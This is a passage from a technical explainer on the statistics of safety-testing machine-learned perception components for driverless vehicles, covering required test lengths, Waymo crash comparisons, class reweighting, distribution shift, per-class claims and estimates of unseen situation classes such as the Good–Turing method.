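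Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in 1993 by a different argument. Suppose an engineer starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely, and then sees *n* trials without a failure. The chance that the next *n* trials will also be failure-free is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. Testing alone therefore gives the engineer good grounds to expect failure-free operation only for a period much shorter than the test.

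The shuttle's target is far less strict, at one miss in 100,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli call moderate reliability. They also found that testing time falls steeply for systems that seldom receive an input, provided testers can present the inputs faster than they arrive in service. The shuttle's test could therefore be quicker than its 300,000 hours suggest. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input an hour needs about 32 years of testing to meet the aircraft requirement, and a system with one input a month needs 16 days.

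They thought this would seldom help real-time software, which handles many inputs a second. The shuttle's camera also handles many inputs a second, but the relevant encounters occur only once in ten hours, so most of the 300,000 hours are spent waiting for them. A crew that staged one encounter every five minutes, around the clock, could finish 29,956 in 104 days. The result would support the same claim only if the staged encounters matched a random sample of encounters from the route.

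### Counting in miles

Most published estimates for road vehicles count distance. Kalra and Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, used the formula for *n*, with each mile as a trial, to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

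| Outcome | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles without such an outcome, to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column shows how much driving would give an 80 percent chance of showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers, if it really is 20 percent safer. For deaths, the hundred cars would need about 500 years. If the fleet were only 5 percent safer, it would have to drive 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish a low death rate by test-driving before release.

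A well-known German estimate puts the test distance needed for an automated motorway pilot at 6.6 billion kilometres, ten times the average distance of 662 million kilometres between fatal crashes on German motorways. Over that distance, a vehicle no safer than existing traffic would have ten fatal crashes on average, and only a 3 percent chance of passing the test by having four or fewer. A vehicle twice as safe would average five, and would have a slightly less than even chance of passing. The required distance is longer where existing traffic is safer, so the same calculation gives only 2.1 billion kilometres for German roads as a whole, where fatal crashes are more frequent than on motorways.

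These figures depend on generous assumptions. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, although police records omit many injuries and crashes, and the death rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles in two decades. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini pointed out that the argument also assumes that neither the vehicle nor the way it is used changes. A software update or a move to a new city violates this assumption, and on the strictest reading the count then starts again from zero. Strigini still accepted the conclusion that a developer whose only evidence is distance without an accident has to wait a long time.

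### From distance to scenarios

Most of those billions of kilometres would be uneventful. In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner (2019) therefore converted the required distance into the number of scenarios a vehicle would meet. They estimated that this was about ten times the number a developer could feasibly simulate.

At 15 km/h, the shuttle covers 4.5 million kilometres in 300,000 hours. With one encounter every 150 kilometres, that distance contains about 30,000 encounters. The developers can skip the kilometres between encounters, because the component can miss a pedestrian only when one is present.

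A factor-of-ten gap is small compared with the numbers in the product rule, where adding one condition with ten values multiplies the count by ten. The gap is small because the required number of tests is calculated from a failure rate and doesn't depend on the number of possible combinations. Amersbach and Winner expected that other ways of reducing the effort could close it. Faster computers should also narrow it, but they won't provide the representative scenario catalogues and good enough sensor simulation models that Amersbach and Winner also found lacking.

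### What driverless fleets have shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving project had covered 1.3 million miles in six years. Its successor, the driverless taxi company Waymo, was covering more than four million miles a week by spring 2026, EVwire reported. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) gives a total of 271 million miles (437 million kilometres) by September. At the 50 million miles a quarter reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), the fleet would have passed 275 million miles within days.

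The fleet has now driven a distance that looked out of reach in 2016. But it did so while carrying passengers, so the conclusion about proof before release still holds.

For common outcomes, the evidence is now strong. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo claims 841 fewer crashes with injuries, an 82 percent reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). EVwire reports 45 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, a 94 percent reduction, over the 220 million miles up to March. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page listed 62 fewer crashes that injured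 pedestrians, a 92 percent reduction.

Dividing the number of crashes avoided by the percentage reduction gives the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. Subtracting the crashes avoided from that gives the number Waymo's cars had. For example, if 45 fewer crashes is a 94 percent reduction, human drivers would have had about 48 crashes and Waymo's cars had 3. The last column below adds the sampling error and treats the human figure as exact.

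| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Recorded | Highest rate compatible with the record, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash (insurers' study) | 203 | 64 | 39% |
| Crash with an injury | 1,026 | 185 | 20% |
| Crash that injured a pedestrian | 67 | 5 | 16% |
| Crash with serious injury or worse | 48 | 3 | 16% |

Chance alone can't explain differences this large. They would have shown up in far less driving than the 161 million miles listed for injuries in Kalra and Paddock's table, because that figure is for an improvement of only 20 percent.

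Deaths are still too rare for a comparable claim. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of 95 percent confidence that its death rate is lower. A fleet with one death would need 435 million miles to reach that confidence, and a fleet with two would need 578 million. Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it gives no separate rate for deaths. If a fleet's true death rate were a tenth of the human rate, it would have a 92 percent chance of reaching that confidence within 435 million miles, which is less than a year's further driving at the present pace. If its true rate were half the human rate, it would need about 1.8 billion miles for an 82 percent chance.

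The human figures are now the greater source of uncertainty. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, describe the lack of comparable data on human driving in a similar operational design domain as the main obstacle to such proofs. Waymo's safety page gives human benchmarks of 0.10 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. An analyst who applied the San Francisco rate to miles driven in Phoenix would expect almost four times as many of these crashes from human drivers as they would using the Phoenix rate.

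The rate also depends on what counts as a crash. The insurers' rate for human drivers, 4.06 per million miles, is more than double the national rate of reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock used. An average can also hide worse performance in some places. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception to the insurers' result.

Analysts can look for weak spots by dividing the data into groups. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) sorted crashes from 56.7 million miles into eleven types and compared the rate of each with benchmarks based on police reports. Each group contains fewer crashes than the whole dataset, so the confidence interval for its rate is wider.

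In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was open. It is still open for deaths, but figures published since then make that position hard to defend for injury crashes in the cities where Waymo operates. Even if the human benchmark were twice the true rate, Waymo would have well under half the injury crashes of human drivers. This result applies only to Waymo's vehicles in its chosen cities, not to other makers' fleets.

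### Why crash rates do not measure the camera

These are results for whole vehicles. The failure probability of a vision component is only one factor in them, as a simple product shows:

pedestrians hit per hour = encounters per hour × chance that the camera component misses × chance that nothing else prevents the collision

The last factor covers many possibilities. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, either of which may detect a pedestrian the cameras missed. The planning software may already have slowed the car near a crossing, and the pedestrian may step back.

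Suppose two shuttles each need to brake for a pedestrian once every ten hours. The first shuttle's camera component misses 1 in 10,000 of these pedestrians, and half of the misses lead to a collision. The second's misses 1 in 1,000, ten times the permitted rate, but a lidar and alert pedestrians prevent a collision in 95 percent of those cases. Both shuttles therefore hit someone once every 200,000 hours on average. Their accident records would look the same, although only the first shuttle's camera component meets the permitted rate.

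Crash counts can also overstate perception failures. Some of the five or so crashes in which Waymo's cars injured pedestrians may have involved no such failure, for instance if someone ran out from behind a bus too late for any car to stop. Crash counts therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on the cameras' miss rate unless the analyst also knows what happened in each encounter.

A fleet could collect that information. If its cars had to brake for a pedestrian only once every 150 kilometres, as the shuttle does, 437 million kilometres would contain 2.9 million such encounters, almost a hundred times the 29,956 that the shuttle's target requires. The operator would have to find those encounters in the recordings and check whether the camera component had reported each pedestrian in time. Finding them would require something other than the camera component, such as the lidar or a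 person reviewing the video, because the component's output does not include the pedestrians it missed.

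## Why does the number of situations still matter?

The number of situations drops out of the test-length formula because a failure probability is an average over all of them. Engineers can also write that average as a sum over situation classes. If class *i* accounts for a share *w*ᵢ of all encounters, and the component fails in a fraction *p*ᵢ of the encounters in that class, then

failure probability = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

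Every encounter belongs to exactly one class, so the shares add up to 1. With two classes, day and night, the shuttle's sum is 0.98 × 1/20,000 + 0.02 × 1/400, or 0.99 misses in 10,000 encounters.

A test on randomly drawn encounters measures the total directly, so the testers don't need to know any of the terms. But if their encounters don't match real operation, if operation changes, or if someone asks how the component performs in a particular condition such as fog, they need the individual terms, and the work grows with the number of classes.

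### Two testers, two answers

Hans-Werner Wiesbrock gives an example of a mismatched sample in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. A program that tells cats from dogs in photographs is right for 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Its maker promises 90 percent accuracy in Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats. Two testers each check this promise with 1,000 photographs.

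| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| German proportions | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the program and the second would reject it, although both measured correctly. More photographs in the same proportions would only make each tester more confident in the wrong figure. The same thing happens with language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites a model that scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another. Its overall score would be 73 percent on an even mix of the two tasks and 87 percent on a nine-to-one mix favoring the first.

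Both testers could have reached 90.7 percent from the results they already had by weighting the accuracy for each class by that class's share in operation: 3/7 × 85 + 4/7 × 95 = 90.7. This is the same as counting each of the first tester's dogs 4.3 times and each cat 0.63 times. Each multiplier is the class's share in operation divided by its share in the test.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The first tester has only 100 photographs of dogs, and any chance error among them now counts more than four times as much. The standard error of the reweighted accuracy is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 photographs drawn at random, so the first tester's set is only as precise as about 335 random photographs. Wiesbrock therefore warns that testers must recalculate the statistical significance.

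The method also requires testers to know which class each test case belongs to and to have test cases for every class that occurs in operation, because weighting cannot make up for missing results. Collecting test cases for two classes is easy, but with thousands of classes, many will have only a handful or none.

### Estimating how often each class occurs

Reweighting requires the share of every class in operation. For a street or a railway, that can mean thousands of figures.

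Wiesbrock's solution is a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ontology formally describes the things that can occur in an environment, their properties and their relations. Each combination of properties defines a class, and the extension gives each class a probability. If 3/7 of the animals in the photographs are dogs and a third of those dogs are black, the class "black dog" has a probability of 1/7.

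There are too many combinations for anyone to enter the probability of each by hand. The modeller instead enters how often each condition occurs by itself, using figures from weather services or railway institutes, and adds rules for how conditions depend on one another. Some rules are strict, such as no snow in warm weather, while others describe tendencies, such as temperatures rising towards midday or high-speed lines having gentler curves than urban ones. A program then calculates joint probabilities that keep the separate frequencies and follow the rules as closely as possible.

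The rules can change the weights a great deal. Suppose 5 percent of encounters have snow and 20 percent have cold weather. If the modeller treated the two as independent, 4 percent of encounters would have snow in warm weather and only 1 percent would have snow in cold weather. Under the rule that snow occurs only in cold weather, all 5 percent are cold. Without the rule, four out of five snow tests would cover a situation that can't occur, and cold snow would get a fifth of its proper weight.

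Wiesbrock built a model of this kind for automatic trains, with weather, curves, signals, stations, woods and two roads that cross the track. The model is a demonstration and leaves out some dependencies that would matter in a real test, such as drivers slowing before a crossing. A full trial on a learned component, with a comparison against conventional methods, remains to be done.

### When to stop dividing

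A modeller can always divide a class further, for example by splitting cats into striped, spotted and plain. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, adapted a rule for when to stop from conventional software testing. In conventional testing, an engineer who tests a car's brakes might group speeds from 0 to 5 km/h into one range, on the assumption that a test at 3.1 km/h has the same outcome as one at 4.9 km/h. Learned components rarely behave so uniformly, so under the adapted rule the modeller keeps dividing a class only until the component is likely to fail equally often in any part of it.

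One in six of the shuttle's night encounters might take place on an unlit stretch, where the component misses 1 pedestrian in 100. It misses 1 in 1,000 under street lamps, which gives the night average of 1 in 400. If the testers stage half of their night encounters on unlit stretches and then reweight by day and night only, they will estimate 1.59 misses in 10,000, and the shuttle will appear to fail a target that it meets. If they test only under street lamps, they will estimate 0.69 misses in 10,000 and think the shuttle is safer than it is. They can avoid both errors by treating lit and unlit stretches as separate classes, or by drawing their night encounters at random.

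The rule is hard to apply to rare failures, because testers must detect a difference between two small rates. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a miss rate of 1 in 400 from one of 1 in 200, they would need about 9,400 encounters on each side of the split. Wiesbrock concedes that testers with realistic resources can hardly carry out the division systematically. He recommends making the model as fine as practicable, because he considers any approximation of the real frequencies better than none. In his experiments with Großmann on an object detector, using even rough frequencies gave significantly better results than choosing test sets to cover combinations.

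### When operation changes

Even a sample that matched operation perfectly can go out of date. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a robot fleet that works in four classes of situation. Its success rate in each class stays the same, but the classes change in frequency, as they might after a new timetable or a change of season.

| Class | Success rate | Share at release | Share later |
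|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 95% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 86% | 5% | 20% |
| D | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Whole fleet | | 96.2% successful | 94.25% successful |

The failure rate rises from 3.8 to 5.75 percent, and the fleet drops below a service target of 95 percent. A monitor that tracks only sensor data statistics may not detect this. Yang and colleagues therefore want operators to record which tasks and conditions actually occur.

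They measure the shift by adding up the absolute changes in the shares and halving the total, which here gives 0.20. In other words, a fifth of the work has moved to other classes. This figure does not show whether the new mix is more dangerous, since work can move between equally safe classes. It does limit the damage, however:

change in failure probability ≤ shift × (highest class failure rate − lowest class failure rate)

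In the example, the limit is 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4 percentage points, and the actual increase was 1.95 points. For the shuttle, the weighted sum gives an exact warning level: the component misses its target of 1 in 10,000 if more than 2.04 percent of encounters happen at night. The present share is 2 percent, so there is almost no margin.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) restricts its reliability results to periods between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment. If the classes are good ones and a change of environment alters only their shares, the operator can put the new shares into the weighted sum and get a new failure probability without further tests. After a software update, every *p*ᵢ may be different. A move to another city may change the *p*ᵢ as well as the shares, because a night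 encounter there may be harder than one on the old route, even though both belong to the same class.

### What an average hides

No term in the sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. A class with share *w*ᵢ can therefore have a failure rate as high as the overall failure probability divided by *w*ᵢ. The shuttle's target of 1 in 10,000 thus allows high failure rates in rare classes.

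| Share of encounters | Highest miss rate in the class that the overall target allows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 |
| 0.01% | every encounter |

A shuttle could fail to detect any wheelchair users and still meet its target, if wheelchair users made up 1 in 10,000 encounters and it detected everyone else.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, looked for weak classes in a real detector. They trained YOLOv12, a network that finds and labels objects in an image, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 road images whose labels include weather and time of day. They then ran it on the 10,000 validation images, sorted the results by weather and time of day, and counted each labelled person as one trial.

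| Conditions | Persons | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

These figures count persons in single images, near or far, so they are not failure probabilities in the shuttle's sense, but the comparison between classes is still useful. The 22 persons in fog at dawn or dusk make up 0.09 percent of the total, so detecting all of them would have raised the overall share detected only from 65.32 to 65.39 percent.

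The 23 percent for fog is uncertain because it comes from only 22 cases, of which the detector found 5. The exact binomial 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7.8 to 45.4 percent. If the detector really found 65 percent of persons in fog, it would have about a 1 in 18,000 chance of finding 5 or fewer of the 22. That would be convincing evidence that it does worse than 65 percent in fog, even though a poor result could have turned up by chance in any of about fifteen combinations of weather and light.

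But the calculation treats the 22 persons as independent, and people in one image share the same fog. If they stood in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, they would provide only about as much information as seven independent persons. The interval for a result such as 2 out of 7 runs from 4 to 71 percent, which no longer excludes 65 percent. The fog result is a strong reason to collect more fog images, but it does not yet reliably measure how the detector performs in fog.

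Herd and colleagues build this caution into their method by recording, for each class, an estimate and an "uncertainty" of 2/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of observations. The uncertainty is 0.0005 for clear daytime and 0.083 for fog at dawn or dusk. The validation set contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Because the method starts from a neutral assumption of one half, it gives a detection rate of one third, with an uncertainty of 0.67, instead of the zero that a plain calculation would give.

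They then weight the class results by frequency to get an overall figure. For persons, this figure is again 65.3 percent, but the uncertainty is 21 times as high as when they pool all persons into one class. Much of the increase probably comes from the number of classes. A frequency-weighted average of 2/(*n* + 2) over *k* well-filled classes is about *k* times the pooled value, so dividing the same data into more classes would raise the reported uncertainty.

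Small classes are also sensitive to labelling errors. Mislabelling 22 persons from clear daytime as fog at dawn or dusk would have raised the expected share found in fog from 23 to 44 percent. Those 22 would be only 0.5 percent of the clear-daytime class, so nobody would notice them missing there. When a system's weather classification is uncertain, the method can split an observation between classes, for example by counting a miss as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

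Herd and colleagues suggest that engineers improve the detector where it performs poorly and the uncertainty is low, and test more where performance looks adequate but the uncertainty is high. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, although 5 out of 22 does not look adequate. Their advice to collect more data for that class, or keep the vehicle out of such conditions, is sensible whichever group it belongs to.

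### A separate claim for each class

A detector can meet its limit on average and still be unacceptable, even when the class it handles poorly is common. Wiesbrock imagines a railway detector that may miss at most 1 person in 100 million. If half of the people have light skin and the detector misses 1 in 10 billion of them, it can miss 2 in 100 million of the other half, who have dark skin, and still average about 1 in 100 million. He argues that the limit must hold for each group, and cites the ban on discrimination in Germany's constitution. To test one group, testers draw cases from the operational profile restricted to that group, so that weather, clothing and everything else keep their natural proportions within it.

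Each such claim needs its own complete test. The shuttle's developers need 29,956 encounters without a miss to show an average miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000. To show the same limit for each of 1,000 classes, they need 1,000 times as many encounters, or about 30 million. A crew staging one encounter every five minutes, day and night, would take 285 years to complete them.

Whether 30 million trials are enough depends on what the developers do with the results. If they release the shuttle only when all 1,000 classes pass, 30 million are enough, because any class that exceeds the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. If they instead run the shuttle in whichever classes pass, each bad class has its own chance, up to 5 percent, of being included. If all 1,000 were just over the limit, about 50 would pass, and the shuttle would operate in those situations despite exceeding the limit.

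To keep the chance of even one false pass below 5 percent, the developers can divide the 5 percent equally among the classes, so that each test has at most a 0.005 percent chance of passing a bad class. Each class then requires about 99,000 encounters (ln(0.00005)/ln(0.9999)), for a total of about 99 million. The allowed chance of a false pass in each test is 1,000 times smaller, but the number of encounters only slightly more than triples because it grows logarithmically as that chance shrinks.

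The component also has to be far better than the limit to pass. With one claim, its miss rate must be 4.3 times lower than the limit for an even chance of completing the test without a miss. With 1,000 claims, it must complete 30 million encounters without a miss, and an even chance of that requires a miss rate about 4,300 times lower than the limit, or 1 in 43 million.

These totals assume that the developers can produce encounters of every class on demand. If they instead wait for encounters to occur on the road, rare classes account for most of the testing time. Collecting 29,956 cases of a class that makes up 1 in 100,000 encounters would take about 3 billion random encounters. At one encounter every ten hours, a single shuttle would need 3.4 million years.

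The developers could give each of the 1,000 classes an equal part of the permitted misses instead of the same limit, but this would not reduce the total number of trials. Rare classes would get looser limits, so a class with a share of 1 in 100,000 could miss 1 pedestrian in 100, which takes only 299 trials to show. But a class with a 10 percent share would need a limit of 1 in a million, which takes about 3 million trials. The total over all the classes would still be about 30 million, and people who walk in rare conditions would get less protection.

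A more practical course is to make separate claims for only a few classes. Yang and colleagues set one requirement for the average over all the system's work and a minimum for each class the developers have identified as safety-critical. In one of their examples, a critical class may have unsafe actions in at most 1 percent of episodes. A test with four unsafe actions in 1,500 episodes meets that requirement, because the upper limit on the rate is 0.61 percent at 95 percent confidence. If a critical class with no test data appears in operation, they want the operator to review whether to continue operating. The shuttle's developers could, for instance, choose children, wheelchair users and unlit crossings, and leave the remaining classes to the average. They would still have to justify the choice, since a weak class they had not thought of would stay hidden.

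### Combining small cells with robustness evidence

Testers could also make the classes so small that one labelled example gives the correct answer for a whole class. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed such a method for classifiers, programs that assign each input to a category. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and apply the weighted sum to the cells. Each cell contains one image and others that differ from it only slightly in pixel values, so it is much smaller than a class such as "fog at dawn".

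The method relies on the observation that, in real image collections, images with different correct labels differ by at least some minimum distance. The analysts estimate this distance from their data and choose a smaller cell size, so that all images in a cell should have the same correct label. They then smooth the distribution of the collected data to estimate how often inputs in operation fall in each cell. The robustness evidence is each cell's failure rate, which they find by generating random variations of the input within the cell and counting how many the classifier gets wrong. Finally, they multiply each cell's frequency by its failure rate, add up the products and combine the uncertainties.

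Dong and colleagues demonstrated the steps on points in a square, each with one of two labels. They divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells and estimated a failure probability of 0.49 percent. Weighting every cell equally would have given 0.30 percent, because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where most of the points lay.

The same classifier was wrong on 1.8 percent of an ordinary set of test points. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the classifier's robustness, but their treatment of empty cells, those without a labelled point, may also contribute. An empty cell has no known correct answer, so they take the classifier's majority answer there as correct. A classifier that is wrong throughout an empty cell therefore gets a perfect score for it. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very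 badly in some regions.

The method is hard to apply to images because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in the input. A point in a square has two values, while each image from the simulated underwater robot that Dong and colleagues also studied has 196,608 (256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each). Even if they divided each value into only two ranges, the number of cells would have more than 59,000 digits.

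They used two shortcuts to make the problem manageable. First, they trained another network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimated the frequencies from those numbers. The compressed versions kept the main features of the objects but blurred the background. That may do little harm when one large object fills the picture, but on a street the blurred part could contain a distant pedestrian. Second, they tested only a random sample of cells around images they had already collected, and ignored the uncertainty in each cell's frequency and failure rate. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, where a few cells had much of the weight, the upper limit on the failure probability remained loose.

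Other simplifications limit the method's use for a pedestrian detector. Dong and colleagues removed images with more than one kind of object, and they assessed only whether the classifier named an object correctly, not whether it located the object or reported it in time. They also assumed that the collected images are representative of operation, though they noted that developers often deliberately make rare categories as frequent as common ones in training data.

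Their results show why robustness can't replace ordinary accuracy. They trained a second version of a wheeled robot's traffic-sign detector to resist small changes to its input. Its average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they concluded that such training can make a component less reliable overall. Small variations of a familiar image also can't replace unfamiliar images. A thousand altered copies of an image of a pedestrian in a red coat give no information about a pedestrian under an umbrella if none of the images contains an umbrella.

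## How much remains unseen after testing?

A set of test images might contain no umbrellas, and nobody can list everything else it might be missing. Developers can still estimate how often such missing things will turn up in service by sorting their recorded encounters into situation classes and counting the classes that appear only once.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The unseen probability is the total probability of all situation classes that have not yet appeared in the data. Suppose the shuttle's developers have recorded 10,000 encounters, and 120 classes appear exactly once. One of these might be a person on crutches in fog, and another a child under a large umbrella at dusk.

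If someone removes one record at random, the chance that it belongs to one of those 120 classes is 120 in 10,000. In that case no other record of its class remains, so it would look like a new kind of encounter to anyone who had seen only the other 9,999. After 9,999 encounters, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is therefore about 1.2 percent, and one more encounter hardly changes that. In general,

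unseen probability ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

where *f*₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once and *n* is the number of encounters. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Celin (2019), in *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, uses the complement, 1 − *f*₁/*n*, which estimates the share of future encounters that belong to known classes. Here it is 98.8 percent.

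The unseen probability can be estimated without listing the missing classes. A class with probability *p*ᵢ appears exactly once in *n* encounters with probability *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all classes gives the expected number of classes seen exactly once, and dividing by *n* gives Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Since (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that class *i* is absent from *n* − 1 encounters, this sum is exactly the average unseen probability after *n* − 1 encounters, whatever the number of classes.

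The estimate's standard error is roughly √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*n*, where *f*₂ is the number of classes seen twice. If *f*₂ is 60, the standard error is about 0.15 percentage points, and the unseen probability probably lies between 0.9 and 1.5 percent. The estimate is less reliable when few classes appear exactly once. If no class does, the estimate is zero, even though a class with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from 10,000 encounters.

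An unseen probability of 1.2 percent is 120 times the shuttle's permitted miss rate, but unseen does not mean missed. As *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out, a rare case need not be difficult, even if it never appeared during development. The weighted sum over classes splits into two parts:

failure probability = failures in seen classes + unseen probability × failure rate in unseen classes

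If the component never failed in a seen class, it would meet its target as long as it missed no more than 1 in 120 pedestrians in the unseen classes. If it missed all of those pedestrians, it would miss 120 times as many as the target allows. Developers can't use the Good–Turing estimate to determine which of these miss rates is closer to the actual one, although ISO 21448 calls for them to determine how much rare cases add to the remaining risk.

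They could avoid the question by testing until the unseen probability itself fell below 1 in 10,000. How long that takes depends on how the rare classes are distributed. Under Zipf's law, a common model, the *i*-th most frequent class has a probability proportional to 1/*i*^β, and the unseen probability eventually falls in proportion to 1/*n*^(1 − 1/β). Halving it then takes four times as many encounters if β = 2, and 32 times as many if β = 1.25, a value that Mobileye's *Driving the long tail* uses as an example for driving. To get from 1.2 percent to 0.01 percent, the shuttle would need about 144 million encounters if β = 2 and 2.5 × 10¹⁴ if β = 1.25.

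### How many classes are missing?

Biologists face the same problem when they catch animals and want to know how many species they have not caught. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) traces the question to ecological papers by Fisher and colleagues in 1943 and by Good and Toulmin in 1956.

Suppose that in the shuttle's data 120 classes appear once, 60 twice, 40 three times, and so on, for a total of about 600. Good and Toulmin's formula estimates the number of new classes in a second sample of the same size as *f*₁ − *f*₂ + *f*₃ − …, where *f*ₖ is the number of classes that appear *k* times in the first. Here it gives about 83.

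Estimating how many classes exist altogether is harder. Celin uses a method by Chao and Lee that starts with the number of classes seen, *F*, and the estimated coverage, *C* = 1 − *f*₁/*n*. If all classes were equally likely, their number would be about *F*/*C*, or 607. Unequal probabilities leave more rare classes hidden, so Chao and Lee add a correction:

*N* ≈ *F*/*C* + (*f*₁/*C*) · γ²

Here γ² measures how unequal the class probabilities are, and is zero if they are all equal. The estimate of γ² from the shuttle's counts is about 1.5, which raises *N* to about 790. A second version of the estimator, intended for very unequal probabilities, gives about 880. The counts also fit a model of Fisher's with no limit on the number of classes. All these answers are compatible with an unseen probability of 1.2 percent. The counts determine that probability far better than they determine the number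 of classes, and it is also more useful for a safety claim.

Celin applied such estimators to recorded traffic from StreetWise, a scenario database built by the Dutch research organisation TNO. The classes were based on the vehicles around the recording car. One version, by Chao and Yang, leaves frequently seen classes out of its correction for unequal probabilities, because classes seen thousands of times provide little information about those never seen. Celin first tried the estimators on part of the database where the total number of classes was known, and then on the whole database.

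A dataset can look much worse than it is if readers mistake the share of possible classes it covers for the share of encounters it covers. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) recorded 1,104 vehicle-hours of simulated city driving and cut them into 113,767 segments. When they classified the segments only by road layout and signs, they had seen every class after 12,233 segments. When they used their full description, which also included traffic, manoeuvres, weather and time of day, all the segments covered only 26 percent of the possible classes and left 3,702 unseen.

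Those figures imply about 1,300 observed classes. Even if each had appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate would be that the missing three-quarters of the classes account for only 1,300/113,767, or 1.1 percent, of further segments of the same kind. Some of the missing classes may be impossible. The estimate is too optimistic for new simulation runs, because the segments came from only 100 runs, each with one random choice of map, weather and time of day.

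### The coupon collector's problem

Another way to decide when to stop collecting data is to ask how long it takes to see every class at least once. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who collect cards from packets and want a full set. With 1,000 equally likely types, the first draw is always new. Once the collector has *k* types, the chance that the next draw is new is (1,000 − *k*)/1,000, so the average wait is 1,000/(1,000 − *k*) draws. Adding up all the waits gives

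1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 draws

On average, the first 500 types take about 693 draws, while the last one alone takes 1,000. The collector needs about 9,900 draws to be 95 percent confident of a full set. If one type is much rarer, with a probability of 1 in a million, the average wait for it is a million draws, or ten million hours for the shuttle.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) give a rule for ending data collection in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*. They take the observed frequencies of the known scenario types, such as "lane change" and "cut-in", and add one hypothetical type with a chosen probability. They then simulate the collection thousands of times to find how many samples are needed to see every type, including the hypothetical one, with a chosen confidence. If the real dataset is larger than that and contains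 no new scenario types, collection can stop.

They tried the rule on four sets of frequencies, three invented and one from a published analysis of American driving data with six scenario types. The table gives the samples needed at 95 percent confidence for three of the sets.

| Probability of the hypothetical type | 15 motorway types (invented) | 6 city types (from data) | 30 city types (invented) |
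|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,991 | 3,063 | 46,007 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,966 | 29,988 | 47,876 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 332,544 | 299,330 | 299,600 |

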